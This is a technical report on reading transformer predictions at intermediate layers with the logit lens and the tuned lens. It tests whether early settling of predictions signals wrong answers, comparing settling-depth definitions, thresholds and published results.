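# Early convergence in a transformer's intermediate layers as a sign of unreliable answers: what the logit lens shows and what it cannot

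## How a language model's prediction can be read before its last layer

A language model's prediction converges early when it settles in the intermediate layers, before the last layer has run. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current models do this with a transformer, a neural network that passes its input through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Researchers can turn the internal state after any layer into a provisional prediction, which often agrees with the final one well before the last layer. One hypothesis is that early convergence is a sign of an unreliable answer, because an answer that settles early may have missed some computation that a correct answer needs. Testing this requires access to a model's internal vectors, so nearly all the experiments use open-weight models, whose parameters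 anyone can download.

### From text to probabilities

Before a model processes text, a separate program splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019 and used in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each token has its own vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. In the largest GPT-2, each embedding has 1,600 numbers.

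The layers work on these vectors. A layer has two parts: an attention block, which moves information from one position in the text to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at a single position. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name residual stream for the running total, which every layer reads and adds to. Write $h_\ell$ for the residual stream at one position after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ for the combined update from that layer's attention and MLP. Then

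$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1}),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $L$ is the number of layers. (Attention also draws on the vectors at earlier positions, which this notation leaves out.)

Three operations turn the last vector into a prediction. Normalisation comes first and brings the vector to a standard size. The variant called LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation; RMSNorm only divides by their root mean square. Both then multiply each entry by a learned weight. Next comes the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token. Multiplying it by the normalised vector gives each token a score, its logit, which is high when the vector points in the direction of that token's row. Finally the softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

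$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}_f(h_L), \qquad p_L(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

If the vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The generating program either picks the most probable token or samples one according to these probabilities. It then appends the token to the text and runs the model again. A hundred-token answer therefore takes a hundred passes through the model's layers, and each pass produces its own series of intermediate vectors.

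### Why an intermediate vector can be decoded

Every $h_\ell$ has the same length as $h_L$, so the unembedding can be applied to it, but the result need not make sense. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) credits the idea to nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who published it in 2020 and also considered why it works. A network could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors arbitrarily between layers. The vectors would keep all their information, but the unembedding would return gibberish at every layer except the last.

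Because each layer adds to the stream, such a rotation would take a large update. To turn $h$ into a rotated vector $Rh$, a layer would have to add $(R - I)h$, cancelling what is already in the stream and writing it back in another direction. A layer with nothing to contribute can add something close to zero. Elhage and colleagues note that information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. If layer 20 adds a component that raises the logit of "Paris", for example, that component is otherwise still there at layer 48. nostalgebraist also pointed to weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

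Belrose and colleagues tested whether layers improve the prediction in small steps. They used Pythia 6.9B, an open research model with 32 layers, and compared each layer's update with the direction in which the loss rises fastest. (The loss is the quantity that training reduces; it is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability.) In every layer, the cosine of the angle between the two was negative at least 95% of the time, so the updates nearly always pointed at least slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. The cosines never exceeded 0.05 in size. That is far more than chance would produce among vectors of such high dimension, but it also means that most of each update is at right angles to the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In a second test, they removed layers one at a time, and only removing the first did serious damage. Both results support the idea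 that the layers revise a prediction in turn, but they also allow for a lot of work in the stream that has no immediate effect on the leading token.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies the model's own last steps to an earlier vector:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}_f(h_\ell).$$

The softmax of these logits is the intermediate prediction at layer $\ell$, written $q_\ell$. At the last layer, it equals the model's output. In terms of the residual stream equation, the logit lens sets every update after layer $\ell$ to zero and decodes the resulting sum.

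Many papers print the formula without $\mathrm{Norm}_f$, including *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, and *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study of how late tokens settle in long reasoning. The step matters in practice because dividing a vector by a positive number keeps the tokens in the same order but changes the gaps between their logits, and those gaps determine how confident the softmax looks. Residual streams differ in length from layer to layer, so a reading without normalisation would show changes in confidence that come from the length alone. The learned weights in the normalisation can also change the order of the tokens. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which traces how models count the characters in a word, takes readings before both the attention block and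 the MLP, and normalises every vector that has not already passed through a normalisation step.

The logit lens rests on two assumptions: that intermediate layers use the same coordinates as the last one, and that the later updates are zero on average. Neither holds exactly, and in some model families the readings are poor as a result. Belrose and colleagues therefore put a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) in front of the lens, one for each layer:

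$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The constant $b_\ell$ stands in for the average of the updates still to come, and the matrix $A_\ell$ translates from the coordinates of layer $\ell$ to those of the last layer. Training leaves the model itself untouched and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, so as to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}(p_L \,\|\, q_\ell^{\,\mathrm{tuned}})\big], \qquad D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

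The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when $q$ gives little probability to tokens that are likely under $p$. Each map starts as the identity, so the untrained tuned lens is identical to the logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

A tuned lens is trained to predict the model's own final output, including its mistakes. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not reward the maps for learning anything the model had not learned. If the lens's reading at layer 15 matches the output, the output was predictable from the vector at layer 15, but the match does not show that the model had finished computing its answer there. Barez and colleagues caution that the learned maps may hide intermediate steps by making early readings resemble the final one.

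### Rough guesses, then better ones

nostalgebraist's first demonstration used the largest GPT-2, with 48 layers, on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest readings were sometimes nonsense. After them came shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones, although some texts skipped a stage. The intermediate predictions drew closer to the final distribution as depth increased, and often came near it long before the end. For most tokens the uncertainty had already fallen sharply by the middle of the network.

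Predictions for individual tokens were less orderly. After the words "model with 175", the model's leading token was at one point "million", but its final prediction was a comma. The text continued with "billion". In another test, nostalgebraist wrote two parallel sentences beginning "when people say plasma" and cut the second off just before the repeated word. GPT-2 predicted "plasma" correctly, but the word became the leading token only in the very last layers, even though a human reader would find it easy to predict.

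These plots covered only a few passages. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) took measurements over a sample of text, applying the tuned lens to four open-weight models on Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top prediction was one of the corpus's ten most common tokens in more than 75% of cases, compared with about a third at the last layer. About 80% of those first-layer predictions had changed by the last layer. When the first layer's top prediction was a token outside the thousand most common, later layers almost always replaced it.

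Readings from the first layers favor common words because they depend mostly on the current token, since attention has had little chance to bring in the rest of the text. Elhage and colleagues consider the extreme case, a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. Its prediction depends only on the current token, so the best it can learn is which token usually follows, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

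How fast the guesses improve also depends on depth. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) measured how often the leading token was the actual next token at each layer of GPT-2 Small. Early layers each added about 1 to 2%, while layers 7 to 9, counting from zero, each added about 5 to 6%, and the two lenses gave the same pattern. At 77,950 highly predictable positions, where one would expect the least revision, the final MLP still moved the correct token into first place at 7,674 and out of it at 3,530, or about one position in seven overall. GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, however, and the proportion may well be smaller in a deeper model.

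### Measures of agreement and of association

The simplest way to use an intermediate prediction is to check whether its top-ranked token, the one with the highest probability, matches the output's top-ranked token. This check ignores how much more probable the top-ranked token was than the next one.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, whatever token leads it:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v).$$

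Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, and about 15.6 bits when GPT-2's 50,257 tokens share it equally. The three-token example above has an entropy of 1.20 bits, out of a possible 1.58. Low entropy at an intermediate layer means that the probability is concentrated on one or a few tokens, but the model may drop those tokens in later layers.

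To compare whole distributions, many studies use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Chen and colleagues write in terms of entropy:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(p) - \tfrac12 H(q).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no token in common. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to measure how a user's stated identity affects the next token, and gives the upper limit as $\ln 2$, which is 1 bit expressed in natural logarithms. The paper justifies using it instead of the Kullback-Leibler divergence on the grounds that it is symmetric, has an upper limit and behaves well when two distributions barely overlap. In the high-divergence cases inspected for the study, the top 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of the total, out of vocabularies of 33,000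 to 152,000, so the measure mostly reflects a few tokens in such cases. The most likely token can change even when the divergence is moderate. For example, reversing the probabilities in the three-token example, so that the first token has 0.09 and the last has 0.67, gives a divergence of only 0.36 bits.

Studies of settling must then relate such a measure to whether answers are right. Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) applies the same calculation to the ranks, so it can detect any steady rise or fall, even one that isn't a straight line. The AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7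 and 0.2, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A high correlation does not imply a high AUROC, especially when the correlation is between averages. Chen and colleagues sort answers into five groups by score and correlate the groups with their average accuracy, which removes most of the scatter among individual answers. If five equal groups had evenly rising scores and accuracies of 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54%, the Pearson correlation would be 1, but the AUROC of group membership would be about 0.52, which is almost useless for judging any one answer.

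### The claim and its premises

This report examines the claim that answers are more often wrong when their intermediate predictions settle early, and that a lens can therefore help find wrong answers. The claim depends on three premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

1. A lens reading shows the model's current prediction. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, introduces the logit lens as the choice a model would make if it had to commit at a given layer. But no model has to commit there, and *PatchLens* adds that the lens shows what information is present in a vector, which may differ from what the model will output or what it uses internally. Elhage and colleagues found that unembeddings interact mostly with a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions. A half-finished calculation could sit in the remaining dimensions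 while the reading stayed still.

2. Settling depth varies with the soundness of the computation. Chen and colleagues assume that a token which stabilises early has received less "thinking", yet state explicitly that early-settling tokens need not be suboptimal. An obvious rival explanation is that early tokens are easy. Belrose and colleagues in fact use the depth at which the top-ranked token stops changing as a measure of difficulty, on the reasoning that easy examples reach the right answer in early layers. On that account early settling should go with correct answers. A hasty mistake and an easy success could look the same through a lens, and the direction of any correlation would then depend on how many of each a test contains.

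3. The variation is large enough to tell wrong answers from right ones. This calls for a test on individual answers, such as the AUROC. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) reports one for a neighbouring quantity, the confidence of the logit-lens reading at intermediate layers, and finds that it does predict correctness. Confidence at a given layer is not settling depth, however, and a positive result for one does not carry over to the other. A useful measure of settling would also have to improve on the probability that the model assigns to its answer at the last layer, which requires no lens.

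## Ways to say at which layer an answer has settled

Studies use different rules for when a prediction counts as settled, sometimes under the same name. Most of the rules are of three kinds. First-match depth is the first layer whose intermediate prediction agrees with the final one, even if later layers disagree. Lasting-match depth is the first layer whose prediction agrees with the final one and continues to agree in every later layer. Entropy-collapse depth is the first layer whose prediction is concentrated enough, whichever token it favors. The three depths are close together for some tokens, but they can be far apart when the leading candidate changes between layers.

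### A ten-layer example

Suppose a ten-layer model is completing the sentence "The capital of France is". Its vocabulary has three tokens, which the table lists as "Paris", "Lyon" and "other". The table gives the prediction after each layer, its entropy in nats, and its Jensen-Shannon divergence, in bits, from the model's output at layer 10. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Layer | Paris | Lyon | Other | Entropy (nats) | Divergence from output (bits) |
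|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0 |

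Paris takes the lead at layer 3, loses it to Lyon at layer 5 and regains it at layer 9. The output is correct.

### First match and lasting match

Write $D_\ell = \mathrm{JSD}(p_L, q_\ell)$ for the divergence between the output and the intermediate prediction at layer $\ell$, and choose a threshold $g$ below which the two count as agreeing. Then

$$c_{\text{first}} = \min\{\ell : D_\ell \le g\}, \qquad c_{\text{last}} = \min\{\ell : D_k \le g \ \text{ for all } k \ge \ell\}.$$

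Every token has both a first match and a lasting match, because the last layer always matches itself. The first match never comes after the lasting one. With a threshold of 0.5 bits, the example has its first match at layer 3 and its lasting match at layer 9.

Under a simpler test, layer $\ell$ agrees with the output if both have the same top-ranked token. In the example, this test again gives layers 3 and 9. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, combines this test with a lasting match. Hu calls the result the settling layer and identifies it with the "saturation event" that Lioubashevski and colleagues defined in 2025. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, a study of confident factual errors, use the same rule under the name commitment depth. Belrose and colleagues also use a lasting match when they measure difficulty by the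 depth at which the top-ranked token stops changing. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) correlates wrong answers with a "prediction depth", which it describes as the layer where the prediction commits.

All these depths refer to the output distribution, whose most probable token need not be the one the model emits. Hu used greedy decoding, which always emits the most probable token, so there they are the same token. With sampling, the model can emit a token that was not the most probable at any layer, and the settling depth then describes a different token from the one emitted.

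Balogh compares each layer with the actual next token in the text instead of the model's output, and calls the first layer at which the correct token leads the "first lock-in". Despite the name, the token can lose that lead in a later layer. Across 204,800 tokens read with the tuned lens in GPT-2 Small, the correct token led at some layer for 47% of positions but at the last layer for only 39%. It had lost the lead by the end in about one in six of the positions where it ever led. This measure requires knowing the correct token in advance, so it can describe errors but cannot flag them in new text.

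First matches can also be accidental. Gupta and colleagues found that tuned-lens readings at layer 1 favor very common tokens, so an output such as "the" can match there for that reason alone. Using the logit lens, Belrose and colleagues found that the top-ranked token in BLOOM and OPT 125M, two older open models, was often the input token itself in more than half the layers. Such a reading matches the output by accident whenever the right continuation repeats the current token. A lasting match is less likely to be accidental in these ways because every later layer must agree too.

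### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen and colleagues measure how many of an answer's tokens settle late. For each generated token $t$, they compute the divergence at every layer and then its running minimum, the smallest value so far:

$$\bar D_{t,\ell} = \min_{j \le \ell} D_{t,j}, \qquad c_t = \min\{\ell : \bar D_{t,\ell} \le g\}.$$

The deep-thinking ratio (DTR) of an answer $S$ with $T$ tokens is the share of tokens whose $c_t$ falls in the last part of the model's $L$ layers:

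$$\mathrm{DTR}(S) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[c_t \ge \lceil \rho L \rceil\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $\lceil \cdot \rceil$ rounds up. Chen and colleagues set $g = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.85$. In a model with 36 layers, such as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, tokens with $c_t$ from 31 to 36 count as late-settling. The later section on long reasoning covers how the ratio relates to accuracy.

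Chen and colleagues introduce the running minimum "to enforce a strict notion of settling", but it has no effect on $c_t$. The running minimum reaches the threshold at exactly the layer where the divergence itself first does, so $c_t$ is a first match. It also cannot rise again, which hides any later departure. In the example, it falls to 0.09 at layer 3 and stays there through layer 8, while the divergence itself climbs to 0.73. A strict rule would use the largest divergence from layer $\ell$ onwards:

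$$c_{\text{last}} = \min\Big\{\ell : \max_{j \ge \ell} D_{t,j} \le g\Big\}.$$

Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) apply such a rule in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*. They credit the DTR to Chen and colleagues and keep the values 0.5 and 0.85, but their formula requires the divergence to stay below the threshold at every later layer. With ten layers and $\rho = 0.85$, a token is late-settling if it settles at layer 9 or 10. The token in the example settles at layer 9 under Yauw and colleagues' rule and at layer 3 under Chen and colleagues' rule, so only the former counts it as late-settling. If 20 tokens in a 100-token answer followed this pattern, the choice of rule would change the DTR by 0.20.

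Since a lasting match never comes before a first match, Yauw and colleagues' ratio cannot be lower than the original on the same predictions. This matters for their complaint that the DTR marks too many tokens to be informative by itself, and for how to read their main comparison. They selected tokens whose last-layer vectors showed a spike in estimated mutual information with the correct answer (roughly, how much one can learn about the answer from the vector), and found that on average 82% of these tokens settled late. To judge whether informative tokens settle late unusually often, we have to compare the 82% with the share of all tokens that settle late, and that share depends on the rule.

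### Entropy collapse

Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, use a rule that does not mention the output at all. For a set of probed layers $\mathcal{P}$ and an entropy threshold $\tau$, the collapse depth of token $t$ is

$$d_t = \min\{\ell \in \mathcal{P} : H(q_{t,\ell}) \le \tau\},$$

with $d_t = L$ if no probed layer reaches the threshold. The score for a whole answer is the average of $d_t / L$ over its tokens, and their sampling method favors answers with a high score. The default threshold is 0.25 nats. To reach it when two tokens share all the probability, one of them needs about 93%.

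In the example, the entropy first falls below 0.25 nats at layer 5, where Lyon has 95% of the probability. Lyon is the wrong answer, and the model has dropped it four layers later. The output would not pass the test, because its entropy is 0.39 nats.

A token whose prediction never collapses gets the greatest possible depth, the same as one whose prediction collapses only at the last layer. A prediction may never collapse because several words would fit equally well, as often happens at the start of a sentence. A high average depth can therefore come from predictions that settle late or from text with many acceptable continuations.

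In Hu's measurements of six open models, entropy first rose with depth and then collapsed in the middle layers, before the top-ranked token had settled. The share of tokens that settled in the top quarter of the layers, by the lasting-match rule, ranged from 33% (the base version of Llama 3.1 8B) to 85% (GPT-OSS-20B) and was above half in five of the six models. The low figure for Llama may partly reflect repetitive text, which is easy to predict. In one run of 2,048 tokens, the model produced only 45 distinct ones. Hu computed entropy over only the 256 most probable tokens at each layer, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. This can only lower the entropy, so the collapse would appear at the same depth or earlier than it would with the full vocabulary.

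### The full vocabulary or only the answer options

The measures so far compare predictions over the whole vocabulary. When a question has a short list of possible answers, researchers can instead compare only those answers, either by rescaling their probabilities to sum to one or by subtracting one answer's logit from another's. Both methods leave out the common words and punctuation that early layers rank highly.

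Restricting the comparison can also create a match where there was none. At layer 1 of the example, Paris and Lyon have 5% each, which becomes 50% each after rescaling. The divergence from the rescaled output is 0.20 bits, compared with 0.67 over the full vocabulary. With a threshold of 0.5 bits, the first match moves from layer 3 to layer 1, where the two cities are equally likely. An even split between any two options would also count as a match, since it is never more than 0.32 bits from another distribution over them. A threshold chosen for the full vocabulary is therefore too loose for a yes-or-no question. Entropy changes in the opposite direction, rising at layer 1 from 0.39 nats to 0.69, the maximum for two options.

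How the options are scored also matters. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) scored 96 pairs of natural-language questions in two ways, by the label of each option ("A" or "B") and by the total log-probability of the phrase that states it. The excursions toward the other answer were about five times as large with the phrases. Some of that difference may come from adding the log-probabilities of several tokens, but a label also has little connection with the answer until the model has matched the two. A study that follows only "A" and "B" might therefore miss a change of answer that the phrases would show.

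### Number of changes and depth of excursions

A settling depth is a single layer, so it leaves out what happened before. One way to describe the path is to count how often the leading token changes. If $v_\ell$ is the top-ranked token at layer $\ell$, the count is

$$N = \sum_{\ell=2}^{L} \mathbb{1}[v_\ell \ne v_{\ell-1}].$$

In the example, the leader changes three times, from "other" to Paris, from Paris to Lyon, and back to Paris. If we follow only the two cities, it changes twice, because neither city leads in the early layers. *What do your logits know?* (2026) counts changes between "yes" and "no" in three models that answer questions about images. The count rose when the researchers added noise to the image and when the object the question was about was less noticeable, so at least in that setting it rose with the difficulty of the question. But a count gives a shift from 51% to 49%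 as much weight as a shift from 95% to 3%.

The depth of an excursion records how strongly the model favored the other answer. Deng measures it on pairs of prompts that differ in one element, such as a negation, so that the right answer changes from one prompt to the other. For each prompt, the margin is the logit of one candidate answer minus the logit of the other. Subtracting the second prompt's margin from the first gives

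$$\Delta_\ell = \big(z_\ell^{a}(\text{pos}) - z_\ell^{a}(\text{neg})\big) - \big(z_\ell^{b}(\text{pos}) - z_\ell^{b}(\text{neg})\big),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the prompts, and pos and neg are the candidates. If a model favors one candidate merely because the word is common, the preference appears in both margins and cancels. The sign of $\Delta_L$ is the model's decision. Deng then takes two numbers from each pair: the deepest excursion to the opposite sign between 25% and 90% of the model's depth, and the last layer whose sign disagrees with the decision, as a fraction of depth. The second number is a lasting match for two candidates, except that it marks the layer just before the agreement begins.

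The invented example has only one prompt, so we can use its margin directly. The margin is the difference between two logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The margin of Paris over Lyon is 1.10 at layer 3, −3.46 at layers 5 and 6, −2.14 at layers 7 and 8, and 2.89 at the output. The deepest excursion is 3.46, at layers 5 and 6, and the last disagreement is at layer 8, which is 80% of the depth.

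Deng calls these excursions "wrong-dips", which fits his minimal pairs because the models got at least 97% of them right. But the formula compares each layer with the model's output, so if the output were wrong, an excursion to the opposite sign would be toward the right answer.

### How thresholds and units move the result

A divergence threshold of 0.5 bits is lenient. If the output gives one token all the probability, an intermediate prediction is within 0.5 bits of it once it gives that token about 29%, even if a single other token has the remaining 71%. A threshold of 0.25 bits requires about 58%, and one of 0.75 bits only about 10%.

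The example shows how abruptly the depths can move when the threshold changes:

| Divergence threshold | First match | Lasting match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 bits | Layer 9 | Layer 9 |
| 0.25 bits | Layer 3 | Layer 9 |
| 0.5 bits | Layer 3 | Layer 9 |
| 0.6 bits | Layer 2 | Layer 7 |
| 0.5 nats (0.72 bits) | Layer 1 | Layer 7 |
| 0.75 bits | Layer 1 | Layer 1 |

At 0.6 bits, the lasting match falls at layer 7, where Lyon still has 85% of the probability. Reading the threshold of 0.5 as nats instead of bits changes both depths. Chen and colleagues presumably meant bits, because they also tried a threshold of 0.75. That would be pointless in nats, since the divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats.

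The entropy threshold has an even larger effect. At 0.20 nats, no layer in the example qualifies, so the collapse depth is set to 10 by convention. At 0.25 nats, the prediction collapses to Lyon at layer 5, and at 0.40 nats it collapses to "other" at layer 1. The measured depth also depends on which layers are probed. Meng and colleagues probe every fourth layer of a 28-layer model. The same spacing here would cover layers 4 and 8, whose entropies are 1.03 and 0.52 nats, so it would miss the collapse at layer 5 and give a depth of 10.

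A higher $g$ lets tokens match earlier, so it can lower the DTR but never raise it. Chen and colleagues tested three values with GPT-OSS-20B on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found a flatter relation between the DTR and accuracy at 0.25 than at 0.5 or 0.75. A higher $\rho$ also lowers the DTR, because fewer layers count as late. Chen and colleagues describe the reverse, as if a lower $\rho$ left a narrower band of layers, which contradicts their formula. In the example, the lasting match at layer 9 counts as late for $\rho = 0.9$ but not for $\rho = 0.95$, where only layer 10 counts.

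Both kinds of threshold also depend on the final normalisation, which Yauw and colleagues leave out of their general formula but include in their experiments. Rules based on the top-ranked token avoid most of this sensitivity and need no threshold, but they don't account for the size of the lead. Paris would lead at layer 4 with 34% against 33% for each rival, just as it does with 50%.

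## When predictions appear early, and when early means premature

A prediction can settle in an early layer simply because the token is easy to predict. Words like "the" and "of" reach the top of the intermediate predictions in much earlier layers than nouns and verbs, and the end of a name gets there earlier than its beginning. Before treating an early answer as suspicious, we need to know in which layers such predictions usually appear and what the remaining layers do afterward.

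### Function words, facts and answer options

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to find the first layer at which a model's final prediction ranked top. They used 100,000 text openings for each model and part of speech. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first ranked top at about layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the top-ranked token matched the output almost twice as often when the output was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a content word.

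Some of this gap is accidental, since early tuned-lens readings favor common tokens whatever the text. But accidental early matches can't explain all of it, because Gupta and colleagues found the same order when they recorded the last time a token reached the top rank, which is when the match becomes lasting.

For facts, they used questions from a dataset called MQuAKE and kept only those that the model answered correctly. One-token answers first ranked top at about layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama 3, while the first token of a longer answer took until about layer 25 in both. The rest of a longer answer came sooner. In Pythia's three-token answers, the averages were roughly layers 27, 20 and 12. If the answer is "New York City", most of the difficulty lies in "New", and "City" is easy to guess from the two words before it. A comparison of settling depths can therefore go wrong if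 the answers differ in length or if it uses only their last tokens. (When the recalled fact was wrong, longer answers no longer took more layers than one-token answers, which matters for the later comparison of right and wrong answers.)

Predictions on multiple-choice questions formed in two stages. The tasks included MMLU, a set of exam questions with options A to D, and a sentiment task with the options "positive" and "negative". The valid options rose to the top ranks in the first half of the layers, and the model chose among them in the second half. On MMLU, the leading option kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" led on average until the last layer. An option that leads in the middle layers may therefore reflect the model's bias toward it more than the content of the question.

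Gupta and colleagues checked the two stages by activation transplantation. They copied the internal vector at the answer position of a sentiment question into the same layer of a run on an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter when the vector came from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it came from a later one. In three of the four models, this switch happened at about the layer where the tuned lens first showed all the valid options in the top ranks. In Llama 3 8B, the options filled the top ranks only after the switch, because lowercase letters and the word "neutral" had been taking up some of those ranks.

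### The layer where the options change most

On multiple-choice questions, a model can switch abruptly from guessing to choosing. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) looked for a single layer where the order of the options becomes fixed. At each layer, they ranked the four option labels by their logits and averaged, over all questions, the rank of the option that the model finally chose. The hard decision layer is the one where this average improves most. (Their printed formula has the sign reversed and would pick the layer where it worsens most.) They applied the logit lens to four models on 100 questions from each of four datasets. The accuracies below are for CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning and on which guessing would score 25%.

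| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before it | Accuracy from it on | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 (56%) | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 (63%) | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 (69%) | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 (80%) | 30% | 56% | 72% |

In Qwen, nearly the whole choice appears at one layer, while in the other models later layers still add 8 to 17 points. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the option that Llama finally chose had an average rank of 1.97 at layer 18. Since no option can rank below fourth, another option must have ranked first on at least 32% of the questions. The hard decision layer therefore describes an average over questions, and many individual answers settle after it.

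Its position stayed the same in Qwen and Llama when the questions had three or five options, and in most cases after fine-tuning. But on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, it moved from layer 18 to 23 in Llama and from 32 to 33 in Granite. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also suggest that larger models select an answer earlier, but they tested only one model from each of four families, so the differences in depth could come from something other than size.

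On QASC, a set of science questions that require combining facts, Qwen's accuracy rose from 70% to 72% between the hard decision layer and the output when the options were labeled with letters. With Roman numerals, it rose from 57% to 77%. The questions and options were the same, so the late layers must play some part in attaching a choice to its label. Near-chance accuracy before layer 25 therefore doesn't rule out that the model already favors the content of one option while all the labels still look equally likely.

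### What the later layers still add

If a prediction has stopped changing, the remaining layers might be doing nothing, or they might be doing work that the reading does not show. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this by skipping layers. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B and ten grade-school maths problems. Write $u_\ell = h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$ for the update from layer $\ell$ in a normal run, and $\bar u_\ell$ for the same layer's update after an earlier layer has been left out. The effect on layer $\ell$ is

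$$\frac{\lVert u_\ell - \bar u_\ell \rVert}{\lVert u_\ell \rVert}.$$

They took the largest value over all positions and problems, so that a layer would still register if the model needed it only occasionally.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers did much more than skipping one in the second half, although both affected the prediction of the next token about equally. In a second experiment, the researchers skipped a layer only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on later tokens. For most layers in the second half, the effect was close to zero. They concluded that the first half produces results that other computations build on, while each layer of the second half adjusts the current prediction more or less independently. Logit lens results were consistent with this division, since the intermediate predictions started to approach the output at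 about the depth where layers stopped having much effect on later tokens.

The number of remaining layers is therefore a poor guide to how much computation an early answer has missed. An answer that settles at 60% of the depth has already passed through most of the layers whose results feed into others, unlike one that settles at 20%. This inference rests mainly on one model and a few problems, though Csordás and colleagues report similar patterns in other Llama and Qwen models.

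They also looked for signs that models use more layers on harder problems. The average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens, did not increase with the difficulty of competition maths problems or with the number of facts the model had to chain together to answer a question. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached a similar result for Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They compared a sentence-completion task, grade-school maths and the 2024 AIME, a competition for high-school students. Neither harder tasks nor extra training for long written reasoning consistently led to deeper use of the layers.

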